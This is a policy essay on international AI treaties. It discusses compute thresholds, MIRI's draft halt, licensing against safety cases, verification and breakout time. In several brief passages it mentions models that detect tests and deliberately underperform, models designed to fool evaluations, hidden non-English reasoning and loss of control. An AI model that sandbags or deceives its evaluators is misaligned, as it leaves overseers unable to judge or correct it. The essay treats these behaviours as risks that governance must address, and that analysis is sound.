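# Can an international AI agreement tell safer training runs from riskier ones, and how could it fail?

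## What makes one training run riskier than another, and what a treaty would have to do

AI companies make their most capable models in training runs, computing jobs that set or change a model's internal numbers and can occupy thousands of chips for months. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted a growing number of treaties to restrict these runs because they fear that one run will produce a system nobody can control. Some drafts would halt every run above a certain size. Others would let safer runs continue, which works only if governments that distrust each other can agree on which runs are safer.

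### How a model is made, and what a FLOP count measures

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is a very long list of numbers called weights. A computer combines these numbers with an input text to calculate what is likely to come next. In pre-training, developers start with random weights and feed in trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and a program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts every weight slightly to make the real one more likely. After pre-training, the model has broad knowledge but does little except continue text.

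Developers then shape the model in "post-training", the field's term for everything after pre-training. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning produces much of a model's ability to act as an agent, working through a long job with tools such as a web browser. It also produces much of the long written reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models write before they answer.

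The usual measure of a training run's size is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations per weight per token, two to guess the next token and four to correct the weights. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

Inference, which means running a finished model, does not change the weights and takes about two operations per weight per token. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes some 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the company could produce 50 billion such answers with the computing used for the one training run. In practice the two activities overlap. During reinforcement learning the model has to produce its attempts before anyone can score them, and producing them is inference. A finished model can also do better on hard problems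 when it gets more computing time to reason, without further training.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes total training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research nonprofit, based the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) on operation counts (FLOP) because they are fairly easy to define and measure. In their notes, the drafters acknowledge that they would rather limit what a trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training, so the treaty uses the size of a run as a proxy.

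### Two runs of equal size

Imagine two companies, each with 10²⁵ FLOP to spend. Both put four fifths of it into pre-training and the rest into reinforcement learning.

One company wants a model that writes software together with a mathematical proof that the software works. In every reinforcement learning task, the model writes a program and proves that it works, and an automatic checker gives the score. The model has access only to the checker. It reasons in ordinary English, which the engineers read but do not score, so that training gives it no incentive to hide anything.

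The other company wants a general agent whose tasks range from email and online purchasing to programming and running machine-learning experiments. Many of these tasks take hours. Between steps, the model passes on its reasoning as strings of numbers instead of sentences, which is faster but leaves the engineers unable to read it.

The two runs would have identical entries on a register of training runs sorted by FLOP, but few people would call them equally risky. The agent could do many more kinds of harm, and do them without a person approving each step. It has also practised some of the work of building its successor. If it had picked up a goal its makers never intended, they would have no written reasoning that might reveal it.

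Real cases are harder to classify than these two. A model with a narrow purpose can still be dangerous. For example, a customer could use a protein-design model to design a toxin. Skill at proving software correct might carry over to finding vulnerabilities in it, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. "Narrow and readable" is therefore also an imperfect proxy for safety, though probably a better one than size.

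Small runs can also be riskier than large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats pre-training, post-training and inference as separate sources of danger, and expects a good part of the danger to come from further work on existing models. Better algorithms will let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a limit that is adequate one year may be too loose the next. The paper accepts that a very large run might be safe if a strong enough argument supported it, and it calls size limits "an imprecise approach" that may still bring marginal gains. MIRI's drafters try to cover some of the risk these limits miss by adding a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training of older models. The weights of many such models are already public, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications.

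### Why one country's restraint may not be enough

If the United States permitted the proof-writing model and banned the unreadable agent, Chinese companies could still build unreadable agents, and American officials would have to ask what their restraint had achieved. A two-player table shows the difficulty. The first number in each cell is the American ranking of that outcome and the second is the Chinese ranking, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

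| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

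Many people see the stakes this way. An essay in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, calls the race misguided but accepts that winning might bring unassailable military dominance, and that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

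These rankings are open to dispute, though. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and rogue agents would cause turmoil everywhere, whichever country's models were responsible. They add that a country racing alone would soon lose its secrets to spies and hackers, allowing its rival to catch up. Anyone who accepts both points should rank joint restraint at 4 and racing alone at 3. Racing is then the better choice only if the other side also races. If the rankings are treated as amounts of value, each country does best to hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

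A different objection is that the United States might be able to hold back alone. *America First*, a Substack essay, points out that a deal with China is needed only if China might otherwise overtake the United States, and suggests that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own AI chips. If that is right, the United States could slow down alone for a while with little risk of being overtaken. The argument weakens as the US lead shrinks, and a long unilateral pause would shrink it.

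Even under the original, more pessimistic numbers, a treaty can hold if cheating is likely to be detected. Suppose a country that secretly races gets 4 if nobody notices, but only 2 if its rival notices in time and races as well. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*d* on average and keeping the deal is worth 3, so a country does better by complying only if *d* is above one half. If a secret win were worth 10 instead of 4, as someone who believed in unassailable dominance might think, detection would have to succeed more than seven times in eight. The more a government thinks superintelligence (AI much more able than humans at all cognitive tasks) is worth, the better the inspection it will need before it signs.

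### Define, detect, decide

A treaty that let the proof-writing model through and stopped the agent would have three jobs to do.

A treaty would have to define "safer" in terms that developers could follow and inspectors could check. Choussat and Khoja suggest, for example, that inspectors could look at which abilities a post-training dataset targets and allow a list of approved fields, such as medicine and formally verified code. Inspectors would also measure how much more capable the model became. A wrong standard would fail even if everyone obeyed it. A pure FLOP limit treats the two imaginary companies alike. A rule that required only readable reasoning would pass a general agent that reasoned in English, and a rule that allowed only narrow models might pass the toxin-design model while blocking a harmless general tutor. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*,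 a talk in favour of a halt, Scher (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to separate benign AI work from dangerous work when checking compliance.

Countries in a treaty would also need a way to detect what the others are doing. Scher compares the problem to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals and each side wanted to check the other's claims rather than trust them. For AI, countries would need to find out whether others have undeclared data centres and whether the declared ones are doing what their owners report. The agent's developer, for example, might file paperwork describing a proof-writer and show inspectors English reasoning produced just for them. Proposed remedies include customs records, satellite images, and devices on chips and cables. Verification would fail if inspectors missed a breach or found it too late for the discovery to matter.

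If the proof-writing company asks, halfway through its run, to add some web-browsing tasks so that the model can look up documentation, someone has to decide whether the model is still narrow. No text written in advance will settle every question like that, so the drafts give discretion to a body. *Article IV*, a draft treaty article that accompanies If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on superintelligence, would let an international agency pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring pointed to "worrisome" abilities or behaviour. The pause would last until the agency deemed it safe to proceed. Much therefore depends on who interprets "worrisome" and how. These decisions can go wrong even when the standard is sound and regulators receive accurate reports. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how such treaties might fail in China, imagines regulators who begin by following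 the rules and then gradually give way to companies and local officials. They underreport one run and let through a test on which a model deliberately underperformed, until a laboratory is heading for superintelligence with the regulator unaware or complicit.

A dangerous run stops only if the standard covers it, the inspectors find it and the body acts. If each step works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole process works about 73 percent of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a vague standard leaves more to the body's discretion and so more room for pressure. A flat ban on large runs would make it easier to write the standard and decide when to act, but inspectors would still have to detect the runs.

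### Where things stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026 no treaty of this sort exists, and the United States and China have agreed to much less. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover the sharing of testing methods. At a further summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Donald Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump said they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. He also said he would not allow strong regulation of "SI", short for "super intelligence", his administration's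 preferred name for AI in general. Bessent reported a more definite understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement, but this concerns the use of AI and does not limit training.

The prospects for international institutions are not much better. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press the other members of the G20 group of large economies not to create new AI oversight bodies, which would presumably include any body that judged training runs. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) describes Britain's G20 presidency as an opportunity, but only if the United States and China take part. Meanwhile, pressure from inside the industry has grown. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately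 pacing automated AI development. Choussat and Khoja note that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for an international agreement. Four set numerical limits in FLOP, but the size at which they would prohibit a training run varies a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Three of these four also set a lower threshold above which a run needs a licence or monitoring. MIRI's is the lowest, at 10²² FLOP, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach in about a week. The other four proposals focus on verification and don't specify a limit.

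There are four competing views on whether an agreement should try to sort training runs by risk. MIRI and others who favour a halt would stop all large runs, because they think nobody can yet tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) takes the licensing view. It proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which development could continue subject to inspection and states would pause it where required. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2040 plan, wants a verified slowdown in which companies let outsiders check their work by opening up "everything but the model weights", as the plan's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo put it in a quote published in Axios' *First look*. Sceptics of all such schemes expect that a body with the power to approve training runs would come under the influence of those who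 want them approved, and would end up protecting the dangerous work it was founded to prevent.

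## The case for stopping large training runs instead of sorting them

MIRI settled for FLOP because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that testing the finished model instead would be no safer, because a dangerous one might by then be impossible to contain. Developers can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

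Developers use scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as its training grows, to predict from small experiments how well a large model will guess the next token. But nobody has a dependable way to tell from that score whether the model will have an ability such as doing AI research unaided. The predictions also depend on algorithms and data staying the same, and both are improving quickly. Testing the finished model is of limited help, because testers can miss some of what it can do and test results are often a poor guide to real use.

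Nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right move is to brake hard. The comparison works for people who already believe that continuing to train larger models would end in disaster. People who doubt that a large general model would escape control, or who expect it to help discover medicines, will want a better estimate of how much training is dangerous before they give up large runs.

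Another reason to stop early is that once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run, inspectors have to police inference as well as training, which is more invasive and much harder. In August 2025 the drafters thought existing models did not obviously have the ability to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. Models have become much more capable since, so governments would need to check that assumption again before signing.

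### What the MIRI draft would ban

Under the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would first form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would maintain the definitions, monitor training and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. Other countries would join later. The rules depend on the size of the training run. The last column of the table shows how long a run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the most computing power the draft lets anyone keep together outside monitored sites.

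| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval, approved methods only, monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions | More than 5 years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions | More than 6 months |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its training code and FLOP estimate and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on a whitelist kept by the technical body. Both would have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model.

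These limits are low enough that some existing models exceed them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The proof-writing model and the unreadable agent imagined earlier would each take 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the upper limit. MIRI estimates that a run at that limit would cost around a million dollars. It accepts that setting a limit too low sacrifices a great deal of value, but prefers that to setting it too high.

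### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen H100s would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second, reaching 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years.

The drafters calculate that a small hidden cluster could pass the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days but would need two years to complete a run of the prohibited size. Their figures assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and a somewhat higher rate of use. On either set of assumptions, the cluster could pass the threshold within weeks but would need years to complete the prohibited run.

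Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot monitor such small clusters reliably. This matters more if someone links the clusters together. A hundred of them, connected over the internet without losing efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days.

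MIRI describes its thresholds as a bet that nobody could build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that illicit research afterwards would not make 10²² FLOP enough. A commenter on MIRI's explanation thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough, which one H100 could deliver in 27 hours. Since no one could realistically enforce a limit that low, the commenter wanted a plan that did not depend on enforcing it. If 10²⁰ FLOP is enough, though, a licensing scheme would also fail, because nobody would notice the unlicensed runs.

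### Why a limit on size leads to limits on research

The FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, according to the estimate that MIRI's drafters use. At that rate it would fall 243-fold in five years, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. A treaty that froze the size of training runs but did not restrict algorithm research would therefore, after five years, permit models far more capable than those it was meant to prevent. After a little over four years, a run just below the lower threshold, which would need no approval, would match a run at the upper threshold today.

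Governments could respond by cutting every limit by two-thirds each year. The 16-chip allowance would then shrink to a single H100 after two and a half years and to about a fifteenth of one after five. By the comparison in MIRI's *Summary*, most consumer PCs have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, so inspectors would by then be looking for home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

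The drafters worry more about sudden jumps than about steady progress, which would at least give some warning. One such jump was the transformer, the network design behind current language models. It cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. MIRI reports that more recent data seem to show a trend much faster than threefold a year. If the true figure were tenfold, a run at the lower threshold would match one at today's upper threshold after two years instead of four.

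This is why the draft restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on ways of training across scattered clusters, and on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would class each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, meaning subject to monitoring and review. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

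Enforcement would largely involve monitoring people. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI thinks this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them. It admits, however, that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue an alternative approach to AI without attracting much attention. Research could also continue in countries outside the agreement. MIRI would therefore make it illegal for citizens of member states to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. It also expects that a country short of chips would need many years to make up for the shortage with better algorithms.

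Halting large training runs would therefore take much more than enforcing a simple threshold. Governments can count operations fairly objectively, but the count stays meaningful only if they also suppress ideas for getting more capability from the same number of operations, and they have no comparable way to measure those ideas.

### Is stopping easier than regulating?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thinks a halt would be easier to enforce than regulation. His paper *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* (2026) responds to people who call a halt unrealistic and propose regulation instead. It sets aside the politics of getting a treaty signed and compares how hard each kind of treaty would be to enforce. His argument has three steps.

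He first considers authorising some uses of AI and forbidding others. Each government must then be confident that no significant share of the world's computing power is going to the forbidden uses, which becomes harder as the number of chips grows. If the United States loses a shipment of chips, China has to take its word that the loss is real, or the agreement may collapse. Allowing only existing models, with no further training, would simplify the inspectors' work, but people could still build better tools around those models or break a forbidden task into innocent-looking queries.

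If the list of permitted computations is to change over time, someone also has to set standards for what goes on it. No set of tests can establish that a model will not "go rogue", developers can design a model to fool a particular test, and each government would favour tests that suited its own models. The two sides could require every model to pass both sets of tests, but Krueger suspects that fooling the other side's tests would still be easier than writing tests nobody can fool. He thinks the agreement could break down wherever it needs subjective judgement and negotiation.

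The last step concerns breakout time, the time between a country's decision to abandon the treaty and the moment it has something dangerous. Where permitted chips and models are plentiful, a government can renounce the treaty and start at once. It might need months to train a new model or days to fine-tune an old one. At the useful speed assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and 10²⁶ in a month. If the chips and the factories that make them no longer existed, other countries would have years to respond.

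Breakout is as much a problem for MIRI's draft as for a licensing scheme, because the draft leaves the data centres standing. A withdrawing country would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters, but a government set on racing would presumably do neither. Krueger uses "stopping" to mean the more drastic step proposed in his *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), which is to get rid of advanced AI chips and the plants that produce them, with compensation for the companies and a bonus for people who hand in unrecorded chips. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this conceivable. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan leads in using them.

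Krueger's version comes closest to eliminating the sorting problem, since there would be no large runs to sort. Officials would still need to define an AI chip, and MIRI's drafters say that no clear line separates AI chips from others. But engineers can measure a chip's speed, which is much easier than predicting a future model's goals. The drafters also considered dismantling the chips, which they estimate might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they chose to keep them so that people could go on using existing AI.

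One reader supported Krueger by observing that bans on nuclear and chemical weapons have been far easier to enforce than limits on how many or what kind a country may have. START I, one of the precedents cited in MIRI's draft, fits that view poorly. It capped each side at 6,000 deployed warheads, and inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in its first few years. START was workable because warheads and missiles can be counted. That supports a numerical limit on training runs as well as a complete ban, but it offers little support for having inspectors grade runs by how dangerous they are.

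Krueger ends with three positions he considers coherent: international regulation cannot meaningfully slow AI down, stopping would work but so would subtler rules, or only stopping would work. He favours the last. Another reader pointed out that a person could accept everything he says about enforcement and still prefer regulation, because its benefits might outweigh the extra difficulty. The reader also asked why he counts a government's temptation to cheat but not its reluctance to sign. Krueger replied that one may imagine choosing the policy by magic, but not controlling how people behave afterwards. That is a reasonable way to compare two treaties already in force, but it doesn't help a government much in deciding which one to pursue, since a treaty that is easier to enforce prevents nothing if nobody will sign it.

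David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, objects mainly to choosing between stopping AI and regulating it. He commented under *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, a later version of the essay, that he mostly agreed with it, but he also wrote a reply disagreeing. In the reply, he argues that treaties, regulation and research complement each other. He says domestic law is the right tool for fraud, discrimination and liability, but no single country's regulator can end a race between countries. Research supplies the measurements that both treaties and regulation need. Krueger has since added a note that he does not oppose other regulation, and that a halt would let countries regulate as they liked without fear of falling behind. Manheim would use treaties to address the dangers of racing, but he does not try to show that a treaty body could tell a safe large run from a dangerous one.

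A commenter on the same essay comes closer to doing so. The commenter wants every frontier developer to submit a safety case for independent review. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The commenter concedes that no single test proves much, especially now that models can recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them, but argues that a safety case can combine many kinds of evidence. It might also be far stronger, in the commenter's view, if laboratories spent half their resources on it instead of the "scraps" they now allot to safety. The commenter adds that a pause would leave development to rogue actors and secret projects, whereas safety rules would keep it with companies that others can observe.

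The point about secrecy is weaker than it looks, because a developer who expects to fail the review has the same motive to hide. The argument about time is better. The commenter believes governments could adopt mandatory safety standards soon, while a hard pause is far from having enough support. If so, a flawed standard may be the only protection available when it is needed, provided that reviewers can tell a sound safety case from a merely persuasive one.

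### Where the sorting comes back

MIRI's draft would still require some such judgements. The technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. Exempted runs may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, with no upper limit. If the proof-writing company asked for an exemption, it would argue that software with a mathematical proof of correctness makes the world safer. Officials would then have to decide whether a very large model trained only to write proofs might acquire dangerous general abilities, which is the kind of question the FLOP limit was supposed to spare them. They might also have to judge the toxin-design model, submitted as medical technology.

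The November 2025 draft has stricter approval rules than an earlier version, apparently to reduce some of this danger. The earlier version, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, let the Executive Council grant exemptions by a two-thirds majority. It also treated a run between the two thresholds as approved if officials failed to respond within 30 days, unless they asked for more time. Under the November draft, either the United States or China can veto an exemption, and inspectors from both must explicitly approve each run in that range. Two rivals with vetoes are less likely to approve each other's dangerous projects, but they might trade approvals, with each accepting an exemption the other wants.

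A halt with exemptions requires far fewer judgements than a licensing system. Officials would refuse by default and could do so whenever they were unsure, so most of their errors would mean losing the benefits of a safe run rather than allowing a dangerous one. But the applications would come from the developers with the largest runs and the most money at stake.

The whitelist is a smaller problem, at least at first. MIRI imagines that monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, so inspectors would mostly check dates. But a developer could use an approved method for a bad purpose, such as training a model to automate AI research, and the draft lets inspectors refuse a run without setting a standard for when they should. The 10²⁴ limit would contain the damage from a mistake in this band. It would do so less well if the technical body added new methods to the list,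 because the body would have to judge how much more each one allowed a run of the same size to achieve.

Research may be the hardest thing to sort. The draft allows work on specific applications and restricts work that advances general abilities, but one discovery can contribute to both. The transformer, now the basis of nearly every general-purpose model, first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation. An official reviewing that paper before publication could easily have classified it as work on an application.

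The drafters suggest several conditions for lifting the halt: a field of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project that would proceed with due caution. They leave the details open, including how long the record must be and whose agreement counts as a consensus. Under the draft, the Executive Council would have the final say.

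Researchers would have to build that record on models that predate the halt and on small or exempted ones trained during it. But the drafters expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, where humanity might not recover from a failure. Even after decades of work, the council would have to approve the first large run on evidence from weaker models. It would have better science than anyone has now if the halt lasted that long, but advocates of a shorter slowdown doubt that it would.

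## The case for licensing training runs against a safety standard

People who favour licensing expect the best evidence about dangerous models to come from models that are nearly dangerous. A licensing body could approve a run slightly larger than the last one, let outsiders study the model for months, and use what they learned to judge the next application. Training would then advance in small steps instead of one large jump after a long halt, so if a study went badly, developers would have gone only one small step too far. This assumes that a small step in training brings a small step in ability, which has not always been true.

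Licensing would also reward companies for being careful. Under a flat ban, the company with the proof-writing model has little reason to keep the model narrow or its reasoning readable, because its run of 10²⁵ FLOP is illegal either way unless officials grant an exemption. If a license depended on those choices, a company in a hurry to train would have a commercial reason to pay for safety research.

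Licensing might also make governments more willing to comply. In the two-country example, a treaty held only if the chance of detection was above one half. If licensing let each country keep enough of AI's benefits to raise the value of complying from 3 to 3.5, a chance above one quarter would be enough. But inspectors would have a harder job, because they would have to tell an approved run from a dangerous one disguised as an approved run, not just a large run from a small one. Even a one-in-four chance of detection might therefore be difficult to reach.

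### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in which the size of a training run determines only whether officials examine it. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose the FLOP threshold for examination, decide how to count towards it, and revise it as methods improved. They could add other measures if they found good ones. Other proposals set such a threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and some researchers want to revisit it every couple of months.

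A compute threshold can miss the training runs that matter most. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The models below that level included some that advanced the frontier. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a treaty that used the same threshold for audits would have exempted most of the 2026 Claude models.

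Above the threshold, accredited private firms would check whether a developer protected its weights from theft, had sound emergency procedures and took them seriously. Public institutes would test the model itself during development, at intervals they had approved. They would have access to its inner workings, which can include seeing the weights and fine-tuning the model, because a tester who can only type in questions may miss what the model could do after a little more training.

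If an institute found an unacceptable risk of misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the government concerned would have to make sure that development paused. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but the pause follows only if they "determine" that it does. With the unreadable agent, they might be unable to do either, because testers could find nothing alarming and still not know what the strings of numbers meant. The proposal has no rule for that situation, or for when a pause should end.

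Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests are weak, citing the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They would therefore let institutes ask for a wider range of evidence. Their treaty also would not exempt an international research laboratory, which several other proposals would allow to train models forbidden to everyone else. It is stricter on exemptions than MIRI's halt, which allows exempted runs of any size.

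It is less strict about who judges whom. The most revealing tests require secret material and security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results. British and American testers have already jointly examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but their governments are allies. China would have to accept an American institute's findings about an American model, whereas MIRI's draft would give it a veto and its own inspectors on site.

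### CHARTS and the time it takes to sign

A 2023 proposal, CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards), would also regulate training runs in the United States and China. The proposal focused on how likely the two governments were to make the agreement and mostly set aside whether it would do good.

The paper predicts that the United States and China would negotiate only after a "risk awareness moment", when so many people fear extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become politically possible. If officials and the public in both countries reached that point and advocates pushed hard, the paper puts the chance of serious negotiations at about 40 percent. It multiplies a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would want the agreement in principle by a 70 percent chance that the remaining hurdles, such as getting China to accept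 inspection, could be overcome.

The most promising route was an informal agreement between the United States and its allies, followed by a treaty with China. The author doubted that China would sign anything that left out countries that might build advanced AI themselves, such as Britain. If only the United States or only China was frightened, it could offer the other something in return for joining.

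One estimate of how long negotiations would take is based on earlier agreements. Nuclear arms deals between Washington and Moscow took 3.4 years on average, and the inspection agreements that richer countries made with the International Atomic Energy Agency took 9.4. The weighted average was 4.5 years. Frightened governments might move faster, so the final estimate was about four years, with a range of two to eight. ChatGPT has existed for about four years, so any technical standard written into the treaty at the start of negotiations would probably be obsolete by the time it was signed. A licensing treaty would therefore need a body with the power to rewrite the standard.

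### What a safety case would have to prove

A safety case could serve as the application for a licence. The developer writes it because they know the model best. They list the ways the model could cause a disaster, work out how each might happen, and argue from evidence that the precautions keep the risk below a limit the regulator sets. The regulator's reviewers then look for flaws in the argument. In the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the reviewers would be the safety institutes.

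The proof-writing company's case might start with a claim that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test of this claim in which novices try a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. If 4 in 100 succeeded without the model and 12 in 100 with it, the model would have tripled the success rate. Someone must set the largest acceptable increase before the test, because otherwise the company will argue afterwards that its result is acceptable.

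Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that such tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help a novice build a weapon, but one that can answer them still may not be much practical help. Safety cases are therefore easiest to write for models that are plainly incapable of serious harm. Once a model is capable of it, the developer has to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model has no tendency to cause harm, and the research behind those arguments is at an early stage. Some researchers hope that mathematical proofs will eventually replace test results in safety cases.

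A regulator could make demands at every stage of a run. The list below applies the idea to the proof-writing company.

| Stage | What the regulator could demand | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The planned data and tasks, a forecast of the model's abilities, a security plan, and results that would stop the run | A serious hazard with no credible answer |
| During the run | Copies of the unfinished model to test, samples of its reasoning, and notice of any change of plan | An ability outside the forecast, or an undeclared change |
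| After the run | Full tests, including attempts to bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning, and reports of incidents | Risk above the limit, or safeguards that testers can defeat |

The company's request to add web-browsing tasks halfway through would count as a change of plan, so the company would have to amend its safety case and wait. This is clearer than asking officials whether the model is still "narrow", although they would still have to judge the amended argument.

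The limit on risk is hard to borrow from other industries. American nuclear regulators aim for less than one chance in 10,000 a year of serious damage to a reactor's core. Engineers can estimate that chance because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often AI models escape control. Small risks also add up across licences. If each approved run carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, 100 runs would carry about a 1 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. If reviewers were wrong and the true risk was 1 percent per run, that chance would be about 63 percent.

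Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wrote earlier treaty proposals, want to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to provide positive evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries must. Ideally, developers would have to show that they understand how a model reaches its conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can do this yet. A regulator who insisted on it would refuse every large run, which would amount to a halt. A regulator who accepted less would have to decide how much evidence was enough, and the companies would advise on that decision.

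### A ceiling on perplexity

A numerical limit is easier to check than an argument that a model is safe. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become and put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This would be a capability ceiling, an agreed limit on how capable models may be, regardless of how they were produced.

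OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a yardstick eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the text has *N* tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N* )

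If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the natural logarithms of those probabilities add up to −4.61. Dividing by four and dropping the minus sign gives 1.15, which is the log-perplexity, also known as the loss. The perplexity is e to the power 1.15, or about 3.2. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about 3.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

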